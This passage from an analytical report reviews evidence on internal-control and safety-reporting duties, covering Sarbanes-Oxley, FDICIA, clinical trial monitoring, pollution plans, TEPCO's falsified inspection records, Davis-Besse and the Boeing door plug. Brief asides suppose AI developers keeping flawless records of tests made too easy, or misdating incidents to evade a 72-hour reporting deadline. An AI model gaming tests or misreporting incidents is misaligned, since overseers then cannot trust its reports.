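| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 302 | All listed companies | The chief executive and finance chief certify each quarterly and annual report |
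| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 404(a) | All listed companies | Management assesses the controls every year |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 404(b) | Larger listed companies | The auditor attests to management's assessment |

A company can have controls, report on them, or have them audited, and each step may have a different effect. The 1977 act is the only one of these laws that requires controls but not a report or an audit. It applied to almost every listed company at once, so researchers have no similar group of exempt companies for comparison.

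The later laws exempted smaller companies or gave them more time. Researchers can therefore measure how much the accounts of covered companies changed and subtract the change at exempt companies over the same years. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession, but not the effect of other events that affected only the larger companies.

The exemptions have also changed over time. Regulators raised the FDICIA threshold to $1 billion in 2005 (*Impact of FDICIA internal controls on bank risk taking*), and new thresholds took effect in January 2026 (RSM, *FDICIA compliance essentials for banks nearing key asset thresholds*, 2026). Sarbanes-Oxley's audit requirement began in 2004 for companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) of at least $75 million. The SEC kept postponing it for smaller companies until Congress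 exempted them permanently in 2010. Congress added a temporary exemption for newly listed companies in 2012, and the SEC exempted many companies with low revenue in 2020.

### Banks before and after 1991

Altamuro and Beatty (2010), in *How does internal control regulation affect financial reporting?*, compared banks above and below the $500 million threshold over the seven years before FDICIA and the seven years after. They looked closely at loan-loss provisions, the money a bank sets aside for loans it does not expect to recover. If a bank estimates its provisions honestly and competently, they should track the loans it actually writes off.

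That link strengthened at the covered banks relative to the exempt ones. Profits also predicted later profits and cash flows better, and covered banks were less likely to adjust their figures to show growth. Altamuro and Beatty found larger improvements in the first three quarters of the year than in the fourth, when auditors are more involved and may catch errors anyway. One would expect this pattern if the controls were responsible.

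The covered banks' accounts also became less conservative, because the banks held less in extra reserves. GAO had complained in 1994 that such reserves were not based on any analysis of likely losses. Reducing them made the accounts more accurate but left a smaller cushion against losses. Altamuro and Beatty concede that whether reporting improved depends on how one defines quality.

LaFond and You (2010), in *The federal deposit insurance corporation improvement act, bank internal controls*, questioned whether the controls caused these changes. FDICIA contained many other reforms, and regulators may have enforced all of them more strictly at large banks, whose failure would do more damage. The act also did not require banks to disclose flaws in their controls, so nobody could check whether the banks that fixed their controls were the ones whose accounts improved.

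LaFond and You then repeated their analysis for each group separately, with mixed results, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010). The improvement in loan-loss provisions came mainly from the covered banks. But the persistence of profits did not change at the covered banks and fell at the exempt ones, which made the covered banks look better by comparison. A rule about large banks' controls is unlikely to have caused a decline at small banks, so only the loan-loss result is good evidence for the mandate.

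### Companies near the $75 million line

Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies that had to comply with Section 404 with those allowed to delay because their public float was under $75 million. The companies that had to comply reported more conservative profits, which Cunningham summarises as lower accruals. Accruals are the parts of profit that depend on timing and estimates instead of cash received or paid, and managers who want to inflate profits often start with accruals.

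Compliance was also expensive, and Iliev concluded that on balance it reduced the market value of small companies. Their shareholders apparently expected the costs to exceed the benefits. The rule may still have been worthwhile, because share prices leave out benefits to others, such as suppliers who rely on the accounts.

Sarbanes-Oxley seems to have made reported profits more conservative, while FDICIA seems to have made them less so. Both changes could be improvements if ordinary companies had been overstating their profits and banks had been understating theirs. But a lower profit figure is not necessarily more accurate. Iliev's result shows that covered companies used less discretion to raise their reported profits, which is weaker evidence of reliability than a loan-loss provision that matches the eventual losses.

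Companies can also influence whether they fall below the exemption threshold. They can reduce their public float by having insiders buy shares, as *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Sarbox Section 404(B)* (2016) points out, or avoid issuing new shares. *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) found that, after Sarbanes-Oxley, exempt companies that raised outside money became 19.1 per cent less likely to do so by issuing common stock, relative to a control group. If companies with something to hide were more eager to stay below the threshold, differences that already existed would look like effects of the law when companies on either side were compared.

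### Reporting on controls without an audit

The smallest listed companies had to start assessing their own internal controls in late 2007 but were never required to have them audited. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* examined companies with a market value under $150 million, comparing those newly required to assess their controls with slightly larger companies that were already subject to an audit. The likelihood of a material misstatement fell significantly more in the first group, as did two common signs of manipulated profits.

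This suggests that managers who have to examine and report on their controls produce better accounts, even if no auditor checks the report. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, though, because the larger companies had begun in 2004 and could have made their own improvements before it started, and the smallest companies probably had more room to improve.

Evidence on the effects of good controls, as distinct from the effects of reporting on them, comes mainly from companies that repaired a known weakness. Cunningham cites research by Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues (2008) in which companies' earnings quality improved after they corrected a material weakness. A company that repairs its controls may also replace its finance chief at the same time, so the repair may not explain all of the improvement.

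Disclosing a weakness does not guarantee that a company will fix it either. Another study that Cunningham cites found that, of 733 companies that reported material weaknesses up to 2006, only 59 per cent fixed them within a year, and 30 per cent were still reporting the same weakness three years later.

### What the audit adds

*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates what investors gained and lost because small companies did not need an audit of their controls. It compares the growth in audit fees at exempt and non-exempt companies (freewritings.law, 2018) and puts the total saving from 2007 to 2014 at $388 million.

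Ge and colleagues also estimate two losses from the exemption. Some exempt companies wrongly reported that their controls were effective and therefore did not fix them, which lowered operating performance by an estimated $719 million. Because investors did not know about the weaknesses, these companies' shares also stayed overvalued for longer, by an estimated total of $935 million.

The two losses together are more than four times the saving, but this ratio is less reliable than it looks. The estimates depend on inferring which companies had undisclosed weaknesses, because nobody can observe these directly. The $935 million is also a delayed fall in market value. Anyone who sold shares before the fall gained what the buyer lost, so the delay was unfair to buyers but did not destroy that much wealth.

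The estimated saving is probably too low as well, because it covers only audit fees. One biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would add $500,000 to its audit fees and $400,000 to its internal costs. If all the exempt companies had saved on internal costs and audit fees in that proportion, the total saving would have been about $700 million, almost the same as the loss in operating performance. The case against the exemption would then depend on how much weight one gives to the delayed fall in share prices.

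Comparisons of error rates are inconclusive. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) gives SEC figures from 2014 to 2016 for material restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. On average, 2.5 per cent of small exempt companies restated each year, compared with 2.7 per cent of medium-sized companies whose controls were audited. The rate was 1.5 per cent for the largest companies and 4 per cent for newly listed ones with the temporary exemption.

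Small and young companies tend to make more mistakes whether or not anyone audits their controls, which makes exemption look harmful. But auditors who test controls may also find errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, which adds restatements to the audited group and biases the comparison in the opposite direction. The simple rates are not enough to determine which bias is larger.

There is some evidence that an audit makes the control report more informative. GAO cites a 2019 study by Guragi and Hutchinson, who found that reported weaknesses were more closely linked to restatements at companies with audited controls than at companies exempt from the audit.

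This evidence may soon matter for many more companies. Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the SEC proposed to require audits of internal controls only for companies with a public float of at least $2 billion for two years running. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the plan in its current form, told the SEC that about 1,600 companies, or 58 per cent of those now covered, would no longer need one. The plan would also exempt companies for their first 60 months of reporting, so it would initially exempt GE Vernova, a power equipment maker with a float of $144 billion.

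The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) argues that these larger companies need the audit less because analysts and big investors already watch them and their controls tend to be better. The SEC admits in a footnote that their controls may be better partly because auditors have been testing them. If the SEC adopts the rule, researchers could compare the same companies before and after the requirement ends, though some may keep paying for the audit voluntarily.

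### How often the warning came in time

A control report is supposed to alert investors to a weakness before it causes an error. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) tested this on companies that had restated their accounts and whose errors could be traced to a control weakness that existed when they published the original accounts. Every one of these companies should therefore have reported a material weakness at the time.

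Rice and Weber studied companies that restated their accounts after misstatements linked to weak internal controls. Only 32.4 per cent had reported the weaknesses during the period of the misstatement. The rest told investors that their controls were effective, and their auditors agreed. The share that reported weaknesses also fell over time, so Rice and Weber caution that a decline in reported weaknesses may not mean that controls have improved.

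Companies that had a control weakness but did not report it were more likely to need outside capital, be large, use one of the biggest audit firms and pay their auditor more for non-audit work. Companies were more likely to report the weakness if they were in financial trouble, had reported control problems before, had recently changed auditors or managers, or had an auditor who put in more effort.

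Much of this pattern fits the incentives. A company about to sell shares has a lot to lose by admitting its accounts may be wrong, while a new chief executive can blame a predecessor. The link with auditor effort suggests that some of the other companies never found the problem.

Rice and Weber acknowledge that their sample contains only companies that later restated. It leaves out any company that found a weakness, reported it and fixed it before it caused an error, so 32.4 per cent may understate how well the system works as a whole. The figure is still the right one for an investor who wants to know how often a serious error comes with a warning.

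Later work by the same researchers with Biyu Wu covered 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Only 134 of them, about 20 per cent, had reported material weaknesses before announcing the restatement, according to Global Compliance News. The American Accounting Association reports that the study also found restating companies were more likely to be penalised if they had reported weaknesses. A company that has disclosed a weakness can hardly claim it did not know about it. The more candid company can end up worse off, as can happen to medical device makers that search their old records.

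Reports of weaknesses gave slightly less warning of fraud. Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017), whose study GAO summarises, examined 127 frauds that lawsuits or regulators revealed between 2005 and 2010. Auditors had reported a material weakness before 36 of them, or 28 per cent. Companies with such a report were more likely to have a fraud revealed within the next three years. This may be partly because a reported weakness attracts lawyers and regulators, who then find frauds they would have missed at other companies.

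GAO looked at 100 financial restatements from 2022 and 2023 and found that company management blamed ineffective controls in 93 of them. This is weak evidence that the controls caused the errors, because accounting rules treat a material restatement as an indicator of weak controls.

### What a clean report is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much a reader can learn from control reports. Suppose 1,000 companies publish accounts and 10 per cent of them are materially wrong. Suppose also that control reports flag a weakness at 30 per cent of the companies with wrong accounts, close to Rice and Weber's figure, and at 5 per cent of those with sound accounts.

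| | Weakness flagged | Clean control report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Accounts sound | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

Of the 75 companies with a flag, 30 have wrong accounts, so a flag raises the chance of an error from 10 per cent to 40 per cent. Of the 925 with a clean report, 70 have wrong accounts, so a clean report lowers the chance only to 7.6 per cent. An investor should take a flag very seriously but take only slight reassurance from a clean report.

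Real data give almost the same result. *The effectiveness of the auditor's opinion on the internal controls* (Radu and Segalin Zanella, 2022) compared 53 companies that restated with 53 that did not. Auditors had given an adverse opinion on controls at 34 per cent of the restating companies, during the period of the error or the year before. GAO reports that the share was 28.3 percentage points lower among the others, which leaves about 5.7 per cent, or three companies. If these rates replace the invented ones, a flag again raises the chance of an error to 40 per cent, and a clean report lowers it to 7.2 per cent. The sample is small, so the true rates could be quite different.

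Both figures fall if errors are rarer. If only 2.5 per cent of companies had wrong accounts, similar to the restatement rates above, a flag would raise the chance of an error to about 13 per cent and a clean report would lower it to 1.9 per cent. The investor would then be confident mostly because few companies make material errors, and hardly at all because of the control report.

Better detection would help more. If control reports flagged 70 per cent of the companies with wrong accounts instead of 30 per cent, a clean report would lower the chance of an error from 10 per cent to 3.4 per cent.

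This calculation measures only how well a control report warns its readers, not how many errors the controls prevent. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 companies published wrong accounts, but 150 would have done so without the legal duty. The duty would have prevented 50 errors, more than the 30 it flagged, but the table would count those 50 companies among those with sound accounts. A legal duty can therefore make accounts more reliable even if its control reports are poor warnings, and the bank study suggests that this may have happened.

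### Executives' signatures

In June 2002, shortly before Sarbanes-Oxley became law, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. In *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) looked for a reaction in share prices. If the oaths had given investors new information, the shares of companies that certified should have risen, but the researchers found no significant effect.

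Investors may already have known which companies were in trouble. The test also concerns a single oath about existing accounts, so it cannot show whether executives who have to sign every quarter for years become more careful, which is the main benefit supporters of section 302 expect.

Some later research is more favourable to certification. Cunningham cites a 2023 study by Bajra and colleagues, which found that compliance with section 302 was associated with greater integrity of financial statements, but compliance with section 404 was not. Cunningham finds this plausible because it is usually executives, not auditors, who falsify accounts. But the two sections came from the same act and apply to many of the same companies, so their effects are hard to separate.

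### Manipulation by other means

Tighter accounting rules can lead managers to change how they run the business in order to inflate profits. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, compared two ways of inflating profits. The first uses accruals, for example by overstating how many customers are likely to pay their bills. The second uses real business decisions. A company might cut its research budget in December, or offer steep discounts so that customers buy this year instead of next.

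Earnings manipulation through accruals rose steadily from 1987 until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, then fell sharply. Manipulation through operating decisions had been declining before 2002 and rose afterwards. After the act, companies that only just met an important profit target relied less on accruals and more on operating decisions than similar companies had before it.

The accounts of a company that cuts research to meet a target can be perfectly accurate, since the company really did spend less. In that narrow sense reporting became more reliable, but investors still got a misleading picture of the company's prospects, and the company may have damaged its own future to produce it. (An AI developer could similarly keep flawless records of a test that it had made too easy.)

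The study compares the years before and after the act but has no comparison group of exempt companies. Managers may have changed their behaviour because they saw Enron's executives prosecuted, and auditors may have become stricter after Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed. The shift between the two methods is therefore better established than its cause. Measuring accruals alone would have overstated how much more honest companies had become.

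### What compliance costs

Companies rarely know what section 404 costs them, because auditors include the work in a single fee and staff use the same software for other purposes. GAO therefore looked at 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2020 and 2022. The median audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year of the change. It had risen by $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies asked their auditors for a trial run, and rose by another $47,000 the year after.

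GAO found that audit fees were 19 per cent higher for companies without the exemption, after allowing for revenue. Its sample was too small to represent all listed companies. An earlier study that GAO cites found that fees rose by more than 50 per cent at companies that lost their exemption between 2004 and 2007, when auditors and managers were new to the work.

Internal costs are often larger than the increase in the audit fee. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, companies with a single location spent an average of about $700,000 on their own compliance work, and those with ten or more locations spent about $1.6 million. Companies with more than $10 billion in revenue averaged around $1.8 million, which is less than 0.02 per cent of their revenue. A company with $50 million in revenue and costs of $700,000 would spend 1.4 per cent, which is why small companies complain the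 most.

It is not clear whether costs are still rising. Protiviti's surveys show internal costs roughly flat from 2016 to 2023. But an audit committee member at one company told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing the company's controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while the fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's demands. PCAOB officials replied that their standard has not changed since 2007.

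Cunningham describes drawbacks of the audit beyond its direct expense, citing studies in which companies subject to it produced fewer patents or spent less on research. Cunningham also blames the rules in part for the fall in the number of US listed companies, from about 6,500 to 4,000 since the act. Georgiev considers the evidence on that point mixed at best, and several studies attribute much of the decline in small listings to other causes, such as the preferences of large investors.

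### Accurate accounts without good controls

Cunningham's point that accounts can be misstated despite strong controls, and accurate despite weak ones, is part of his broader case against the act. He argued to Congress in 2025 that companies have learned to design controls that are easy to audit instead of controls that work, and that auditors document these controls when they could be spending the time on difficult accounting judgements. He cites research by the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, on material restatements from 2013 to 2022. In any given year, only 8 to 26 per cent of the control reports issued before the restatements had mentioned an issue that later led to one.

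Weak controls can make errors much more likely without making them certain, so the fact that good controls and accurate accounts do not always go together proves little. In the invented example, 45 of the 75 companies with a flagged weakness had sound accounts, but a flagged company was still four times as likely as the average company to have made an error.

The restatement figures are strong evidence that control reports give poor warning of errors, and they agree with Rice and Weber's figures. But they cover only companies that got their accounts wrong, so they cannot show how many errors good controls prevented at other companies.

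Cunningham also argues that the act cannot have reduced errors much, because restatements are still common. They peaked at 1,788 in 2006 and numbered 479 in 2024, up 10 per cent on the previous year. But these counts depend on much more than controls. The 2006 peak came soon after companies and auditors began testing controls under the act, and this testing probably uncovered old errors. A surge in 2021 came mainly from shell companies that had raised money to buy other businesses and had to correct their accounts for two technical reasons.

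Other rules may have increased errors in financial reports. The SEC shortened the deadlines for annual reports in 2003. It now cites research showing that companies forced to file faster became more likely to publish accounts they later had to restate. In one of the studies, the increase was temporary and did not affect the largest companies, which could presumably afford more staff.

The complaint about auditors' time is harder to answer. It rests mostly on what practitioners say, but the rise from 3,000 to 8,000 hours at one company shows how much work control testing can take. The audit firms EY and Deloitte, which earn fees from this testing, reply that it reveals weaknesses that an ordinary audit of the accounts may miss.

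Even Cunningham would keep controls and management's duty to assess them, but he would exempt more low-revenue companies from the audit and give more weight to executives' certifications and board oversight. The studies give that position some support, since the smallest companies improved after they had to assess their own controls without an audit. They give less support to relying on management's word, because the companies that wrongly reported effective controls in Ge and colleagues' study had no audit of those controls.

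## Evidence from clinical trials, pollution control, nuclear power and aircraft manufacture

Company accounts record money, while AI developers' safety reports record technical facts, such as what a model did and under which conditions. Drug companies, chemical plants, nuclear operators and aircraft makers also have to record technical facts about safety, so in this respect their experience is closer to AI testing. In clinical trials and pollution control, researchers have measured what checking and planning duties achieve, sometimes in randomised experiments. The evidence from nuclear power and aircraft manufacture comes from investigations of particular failures, which explain in detail how controls broke down but not how often this happens.

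### Checking trial data against patients' records

When a hospital takes part in a clinical trial, its staff copy observations from patients' medical records into forms for the company running the trial. In source data verification, a monitor visits the hospital and compares the forms with the original records, much as a reviewer might trace a figure in a system card back to the logs. Drug companies have traditionally checked most entries this way, although the international guideline doesn't require it. The visits can account for up to a quarter of a trial's cost.

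*Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) analysed 1,168 completed trials in which monitors had verified at least 30 per cent of the data. In the median trial, this verification led to corrections in 1.1 per cent of all entries. All methods together, including automatic software checks, led to corrections in 3.7 per cent.

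The errors that monitors find also tend to be harmless. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* compared verified and unverified data from a trial with 533 patients. The errors were mostly random copying mistakes, which affected one secondary analysis but did not change the trial's main conclusion. Monitors had checked every entry but still missed four patients who should not have been in the trial. In a more recent trial, checkers rechecked 340,532 entries and found errors in only 0.36 per cent, according to *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification*.

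Visits seem more useful for finding things that hospitals left out. Someone in the company's office can easily spot a blank box for blood pressure, but can't tell that a patient fainted at home unless the hospital reports it. Sheetz and colleagues found that hospitals entered 7.5 per cent of adverse events (medical problems during the trial) within a day of a monitor's check and 11.8 per cent within a week. For serious adverse events, the figures were 1.7 and 3.6 per cent. Hospitals would have reported some of these events anyway, for example when a laboratory result arrived late, so the visits led to only some of these entries.

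Comparing entries also misses problems in how a hospital runs a trial. Eight drug companies gave Sheetz and colleagues 1,376 serious audit findings, drawn from their most common types. Only 11 per cent concerned source data verification. Another 39 per cent concerned matters a monitor could find by reading the records more broadly, such as whether staff had properly documented patients' consent. A further 28 per cent concerned poor oversight by the doctor in charge.

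The researchers had an interest in the answer. Most worked for drug companies, which pay for the visits, and three worked for Medidata, the software company that supplied the data. The correction rate is also an imperfect measure of the value of checking, because nobody knows how many errors the monitors missed. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, a review of the literature, found no absolute measure of how accurate the checks are. Correcting 1.1 per cent of entries leaves errors in about 0.1 per cent if monitors catch 90 per cent of errors, but in another 1.1 per cent if they catch only half. The correction rate also doesn't show how careless hospitals would become if they knew that nobody would check.

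### Targeted against exhaustive checking

Many trials now use risk-based monitoring, which concentrates on the data and hospitals where an error would matter most. Staff may also use statistics to look for odd patterns across hospitals. This can reveal invented data that a comparison with the hospital's records would miss if those records were invented too.

The Cochrane review *Monitoring strategies for clinical intervention studies* (2021) found only eight eligible studies. Two large ones compared risk-based monitoring with extensive site visits. Serious problems were about equally common under both (risk ratio 1.03), but the margin of error ran from 0.80 to 1.33, so risk-based monitoring could leave as many as a third more serious problems or a fifth fewer. Extensive visits cost up to 3.4 times as much. One of the two studies, *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site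 monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017), randomly assigned hospitals to one method or the other, so differences between the hospitals are unlikely to explain its result.

Stopping visits altogether is riskier. In one experiment in the Cochrane review, hospitals were randomly assigned to receive yearly visits or none, while both groups had central checks and checked their own work. Serious problems were found for 6.4 per cent of patients at the visited hospitals and 3.8 per cent at the others. Because the assignment was random, the unvisited hospitals probably had about as many problems, and roughly two in five of those that a visit would have revealed went unnoticed. The visits cost about $2 million.

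Targeted checks also need good warning signs. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* paired 42 hospitals whose data had raised concerns with 42 similar ones whose data had not. Monitors found new serious problems at 88 per cent of the first group and 81 per cent of the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The warning signs looked more useful when the researchers excluded problems with renewing patients' consent (86 per cent against 60). Still, visiting only the hospitals with warning signs would have missed serious problems at most of the others.

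*Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* reports that monitors at a Swiss hospital that used risk-based monitoring feared infrequent visits would miss systematic errors. The evidence supports checking fewer routine entries, but not relying on warning signs alone. A company can also visit some hospitals at random to look for problems that the warning signs miss.

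### Pollution plans and self-reported emissions

A legal duty to keep internal controls leaves companies to design most of the controls themselves. Regulators have tried a similar approach to pollution. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) calls it management-based regulation. The law requires companies to study their own processes and write a plan for reducing risk, without prescribing a pollution limit or a technology. Industry bodies sometimes impose such duties too. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes a chemical industry programme that requires managers to assess accident risks, plan for emergencies and train employees, but sets no level of safety that a plant must reach.

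By the 1990s, 14 US states required manufacturers to write plans for preventing toxic pollution. Bennear used data on about 31,000 plants to compare changes in toxic releases in these states with changes elsewhere. Reported releases fell by about 30 per cent more where the law required plans. The effect lasted about six years after the requirement began and then faded, perhaps because plants found the cheapest improvements when they wrote their first plans and had fewer left to find later.

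This is encouraging for internal control, since most of these states did not require plants to carry out their plans. But the data on releases come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report their own emissions, often from estimates instead of measurements. The study therefore measures its outcome with the same self-reports whose reliability is in doubt. A plant could lower its reported emissions by polluting less or by choosing an estimation method that gives lower figures. Planning could also raise reported emissions if staff studying their processes discovered releases they had never reported. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* similarly notes that closer monitoring by regulators could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulator can verify them.

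Reporting thresholds can also make releases appear to fall more than they did. A plant that uses slightly less of a chemical may no longer have to report it, and its recorded releases then drop to zero. In later work on Massachusetts, Bennear estimated that this could explain up to 40 per cent of the fall in reported releases there.

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the inventory with independent data, the air concentrations measured by government monitors. When reported emissions fell sharply, measured concentrations did not always fall by a similar amount. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in the reports also suggested that some plants had not reported accurately. The planning laws probably reduced pollution, but the size of the reduction is much less certain than the 30 per cent figure suggests.

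Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies that promise to police themselves really do so. They studied US industrial plants under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to auditing their own compliance. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor compliance record were less likely to follow through. Self-policing therefore worked best with close outside supervision, and worst at the companies that most needed to improve. (The role of penalties in the Gujarat experiment points the same way.)

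### Tokyo Electric's inspection records

The first nuclear case involved deliberate falsification. In 2002, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) admitted that staff had concealed cracks and repairs at its nuclear plants. TEPCO investigated 29 suspected cases and found misconduct in 16, which it lists in *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified (16 cases)*.

Many of the cases concerned the core shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor core. In six cases, English-language inspection reports mentioned cracks or signs of cracks in the shroud that were missing from the Japanese versions, so anyone who read both could have noticed. In one of these cases, TEPCO asked for the cracks to be deleted from the English report too, to prepare for a check by the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which then regulated nuclear plants. Staff also used a metal plate to hide cracks from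 ministry inspectors, and at another reactor they painted repair clamps black to conceal them.

In five cases TEPCO gave the regulator a false date for when it had found the cracks. At one reactor, staff confirmed cracks in May 2001 but reported finding them on 6 July. AI developers could evade New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents in the same way.

TEPCO had internal audits and quality assurance procedures, but by its own account they "did not act effectively on the problems". Staff believed they did not have to report a fault if it posed no danger. They deleted records to avoid arguments over whether they should have reported a problem, then falsified dates to keep the story consistent. Japanese rules also gave them a reason to hide cracks. The rules set no standard for how much cracking was acceptable in a working reactor, so reporting even a minor crack could lead to a costly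 shutdown.

The truth came out because a former inspector for General Electric (GE), which had carried out the inspections, warned the regulator. The regulator acted slowly. According to TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events*, the ministry telephoned the company in July 2000 and asked it to verify a report about one reactor. TEPCO replied the next day, and they then exchanged letters and held talks for nearly two years. In May 2002, GE told TEPCO that there might be 24 more cases. The public learned of the affair that August. Officials had meanwhile given TEPCO the informant's name, according to The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002).

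The regulator relied on GE's copies of the records. TEPCO had destroyed some of its own copies a year after the inspections, and GE supplied the missing documents, according to Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal*.

Even then, TEPCO's review was incomplete. In November 2002, TEPCO (2002) told the regulator that a full examination, still in progress, had found no new fraud that broke technical rules or reporting duties. Four years later, the government ordered another review after the discovery of false cooling-water data. That review found that staff had falsified technical data nearly 200 times from 1977 to 2002, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*.

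### Davis-Besse

US rules set 18 quality assurance criteria for nuclear plants. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, staff had recorded warning signs for years, including deposits of boric acid on top of the reactor vessel, which they noted in the corrective action programme. The acid comes from the reactor's cooling water and can eat through ordinary steel. The nuclear regulator, the NRC, had an inspector based at the plant, who was shown a photograph of rust and acid on the vessel in 2000. GAO's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004) reproduces the photograph.

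In March 2002, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle on the reactor vessel's lid when the nozzle tipped to one side. Beside it they found a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches, where the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining was left to hold back the reactor's pressure, which it was not designed to do, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water.

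The NRC task force concluded that the event was preventable. The agency and the industry had both recognised the danger about ten years earlier, but they judged it unlikely because they expected inspections to reveal a leak before it did much damage. The NRC accepted this without independently checking how well plants carried out the inspections. The agency and the industry also expected the acid to dry into harmless crystals. Tests had shown that acid solution could eat away about four inches of steel a year, but few NRC staff knew the results.

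The NRC had a late chance to find the cavity. In 2001, after another plant discovered dangerous cracks, the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a shutdown planned for the spring. The NRC prepared an order to close the plant, but accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002 after FirstEnergy sent more information.

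FirstEnergy's letters to the NRC that autumn overstated how thoroughly staff had inspected the lid in earlier shutdowns, when acid deposits had blocked part of the view. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and it agreed to pay $28 million. Juries later convicted two former employees. The plant's own records contained much of the evidence against the letters, so comparing the two would have exposed the problem before the NRC decided.

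### The Boeing door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening for an emergency exit that the airline doesn't need. Four bolts should have held it in place. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that all four were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft (*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug*, 2025).

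In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory had to open the plug, which meant removing the bolts, so that a contractor could replace five faulty rivets. As a control, Boeing required a removal record for such work, listing the steps for putting everything back and the inspections that had to follow, but nobody created one. Someone later closed the plug without the bolts, when nobody from the team allowed to do this work was on duty, and other workers installed a wall panel over it.

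At least some staff knew the rule. The day before the plug was opened, someone wrote in a messaging tool: "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first." But the tool was not part of the aircraft's production records. The inspector who gave the final approval for the rivet work checked that every listed step had a signature but did not look at the aircraft. The list did not mention the plug because there was no removal record.

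An earlier check on the same job had worked. The contractor's mechanic recorded that he had replaced the rivets, but Boeing's quality staff reported the same day that they were "just painted over". Boeing insisted on proper repairs, which required opening the plug.

The instruction explaining the removal rule was more than 50 pages long and gave more exceptions than guidance on when workers needed a record. Boeing revised it substantially 11 times between 2013 and 2023. It featured in 16 cases of non-compliance with federal rules from 2018 to 2023, nine of which Boeing disclosed itself. The company responded with reminders, training and further revisions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted each response, but the NTSB found that none of these measures fixed the problem.

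The FAA's records made the pattern hard to see. In the year before the plug was opened, the agency's audits of the factory listed 68 alleged violations, but none specifically mentioned the removal instruction. The FAA also usually destroyed records of violations five years after closing a case, and the NTSB asked it to keep them longer.

Boeing's proposed design change relies less on paperwork. Removed bolts would hang from cords in plain view, and workers could not install the wall panel until extra devices had secured the plug. A mechanic who had never read the instruction would find it much harder to leave the bolts out.

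### Where the checks looked

In these cases, what the checkers relied on made a large difference.

| Case | What the check relied on | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing rivets | The rivets themselves | The check, on the same day |
| Boeing door plug | Signatures on a list | The accident |
| TEPCO | The company's own reports and replies | A former GE inspector and GE's records |
| Davis-Besse | The operator's account of its inspections | A nozzle that moved during repairs |
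| Toxic releases | Plants' own estimates | Government air monitors |

A checker who reads only the company's own records can confirm that they are consistent, but will usually not notice if a record is false or was never created. The checks that worked examined the object itself or used evidence that the company did not control. Full source data verification in clinical trials finds so little partly because it mostly compares documents that the same hospital wrote.

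Failures also lasted longer when following the rule was costly or difficult. TEPCO's staff feared a shutdown, FirstEnergy wanted to keep its reactor running until spring, and Boeing's mechanics faced 50 pages of instructions for a task that most of them never performed. More rules would not have removed those pressures, and Boeing's repeated additions to its instruction made it harder to use.

The regulators of all three companies had some warning. Japan's regulator had a tip, the NRC knew about the cracks at other plants, and the FAA had records of earlier violations. But the Japanese regulator and the NRC each relied on the company to investigate itself, and the FAA approved remedies without establishing whether they worked. These cases fit Short and Toffel's finding about close supervision well.

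### What famous failures hide

Every company in these cases had extensive controls, but that doesn't show that controls are ineffective. The law required controls across both industries, so investigators would have found them at any company that failed. Suppose 1,000 factories follow the same rule and three have a serious accident. All three accident reports will describe a factory with the rule, but they can't show whether there would have been 30 accidents without it or still only three.

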